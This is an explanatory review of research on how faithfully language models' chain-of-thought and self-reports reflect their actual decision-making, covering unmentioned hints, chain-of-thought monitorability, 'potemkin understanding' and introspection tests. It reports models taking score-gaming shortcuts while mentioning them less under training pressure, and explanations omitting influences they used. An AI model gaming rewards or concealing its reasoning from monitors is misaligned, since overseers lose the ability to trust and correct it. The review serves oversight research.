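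When a model's explanation leaves out a hint that the model used, readers can overestimate or underestimate the model's ability. If the hint is correct, the model may copy the answer and write reasoning that makes it seem to know the subject. But someone who reads only the reasoning might also conclude that the model overlooked the hint, when it had read and used it.

### What the final answer omits

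Many models write their reasoning in a separate block, which users may not see, before giving an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 55.4% of cases. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed most of the mentions.

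Young found the same pattern and concludes that models suppress what they have recognised, which goes further than the evidence. Young asked the models to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so they may have left out the hint for the same reason that Shin's models left out the star while counting ribs. A researcher would have to ask the models what influenced their answers to find out whether they would conceal the hint.

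### Influence without a mention

A hint can also change a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which let it justify the hinted answer. In another, it skipped options it would otherwise have considered. A reader could spot the bad step that led to the answer, but not the hint that prompted it.

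*Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways an unmentioned hint could affect a model's reasoning. It might cause one plainly illogical step, which a careful reader could catch, or it might slightly bias many steps that each look fine, which would be much harder to notice. It might also act only at the start, when the model frames the question, or only at the end, when the model weighs the evidence. The researchers restart the model's reasoning from different points and see how the final answers change.

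Training can make a model mention a behaviour less often without making the behaviour less common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google report on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the behaviour was disappearing, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a similar run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

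### Reasoning without written steps

Sometimes a model has no written reasoning to leave anything out of. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, so it did all the work in its internal states. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how this ability grows. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Models reason better without written steps if their base model has a lower perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text:

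perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ_i ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in a text and p_i is the probability the model gave token i before seeing it. If the model gives every token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens each time. If it gives every token 50%, its perplexity is 2.

Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through some of its layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before writing each token. The post also collects evidence that models with better perplexity tend to be more capable without written reasoning. It urges developers to publish how long a task their models can complete without it.

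These findings don't show that models leave out more of their reasoning when they are free to write it down. A model with lower perplexity is usually better at most things, including reasoning in writing, and may still write out its steps when that helps. OpenAI treats the ability to reason without writing as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. But if a model can do a step without writing it down, the step's absence from its written reasoning is weaker evidence that the model didn't do it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models.

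An evaluator can measure this ability by turning off written reasoning and scoring only the answers. This score will probably understate what the model can do when it is allowed to write, since writing helps with calculation and even with recalling simple facts. The evaluator should therefore compare it with the model's score on the same questions with reasoning turned on. If the two scores are close, the model doesn't need written steps for those questions, and the steps it writes may have little to do with how it finds the answers.

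### Correct definitions and failed applications

Grading explanations can also make a model look better than it is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether something was an example, producing an example, or editing one.

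The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When judging examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report this as 0.55 because they double the error rate so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

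Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and their own haikus wrong, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands the concept. If a model can give the right definition and still make mistakes no person would, its definition is much weaker evidence. The researchers call this combination "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress a Russian empress.

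The comparison with people is less certain than this suggests, because the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They show examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but plenty of people can define a sonnet and still write a bad one. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may fail much less often.

The researchers also tested whether models agreed with themselves. A model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then classified it in a new conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 applied concepts about as badly as the other models, failing 39% of the production tasks, so a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. The researchers generally attribute the failures to models holding conflicting ideas of the same concept, but that can't be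 the main cause of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes.

In another test, a model wrote a new question, answered it and graded its own answer. The researchers counted a disagreement between the answer and the grade as a failure of understanding. In their example, two people's great-grandfathers were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. A model can therefore fail this test by marking a correct answer wrong as well as by giving a wrong answer.

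### Do the report and the decision share a cause?

A model might explain a decision accurately without drawing on the process that led to the decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose checking whether the same parts of the network produce both the decision and the explanation.

They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had a hidden weight for each attribute and preferred the option with the higher total:

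U(x) = Σ_i p_i × (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

Here x_i is the option's value on attribute i, min_i and max_i are the lowest and highest possible values, and p_i is the hidden weight, from −100 to 100. The training examples gave only the choices, not the weights. Because the researchers had chosen the weights at random, the model couldn't work them out from common sense.

The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained the model's own choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state its weights, which it had never been trained to do. The table gives two correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

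| Training steps | Weights behind the model's choices and the hidden weights | Weights the model stated and those behind its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model used preferences that it could barely report, much as GY could use visual information while denying that he saw anything. An evaluator who asked the model to state the weights would have concluded that it had learned little. This was true only when the model had to answer immediately. In a single run with written reasoning turned on, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though it may have worked out its preferences by imagining some choices instead of recalling them.

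Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for later layers to put it into words. When they removed, layer by layer, what the model had learned, its behaviour changed five or six layers earlier in the version trained for 3,000 steps than in the version trained for 1,000. They also trained a smaller model that had learned the choices but couldn't report the weights. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

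To test for a shared cause, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. In each pair, one model started from the 1,000-step version and the other from the 3,000-step version. Both made good choices, but only the second reported its weights accurately. The researchers gradually switched on what each model had learned about its character and estimated how much each component contributed to the output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two lists of contributions on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

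The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (margin of error for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect, so the estimates weren't just an artefact of the scoring method.

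The test doesn't require anyone to read the report, so in principle it could work for claims that nobody can check, but it is much less reliable for a single model than for a group. Scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, and if the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. All the accurate reporters in this comparison also started from the version with more training, which might have raised their similarity for some other reason.

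The researchers acknowledge that a low score is weak evidence against a report. Some models that reported their weights accurately scored low, and they may have arrived at those weights by a method that had little to do with their choices. Even before the training, most of the models could describe their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. For example, a model might report a preference for quiet hotels because most people prefer them, and the report could match its choices without drawing on whatever produced them.
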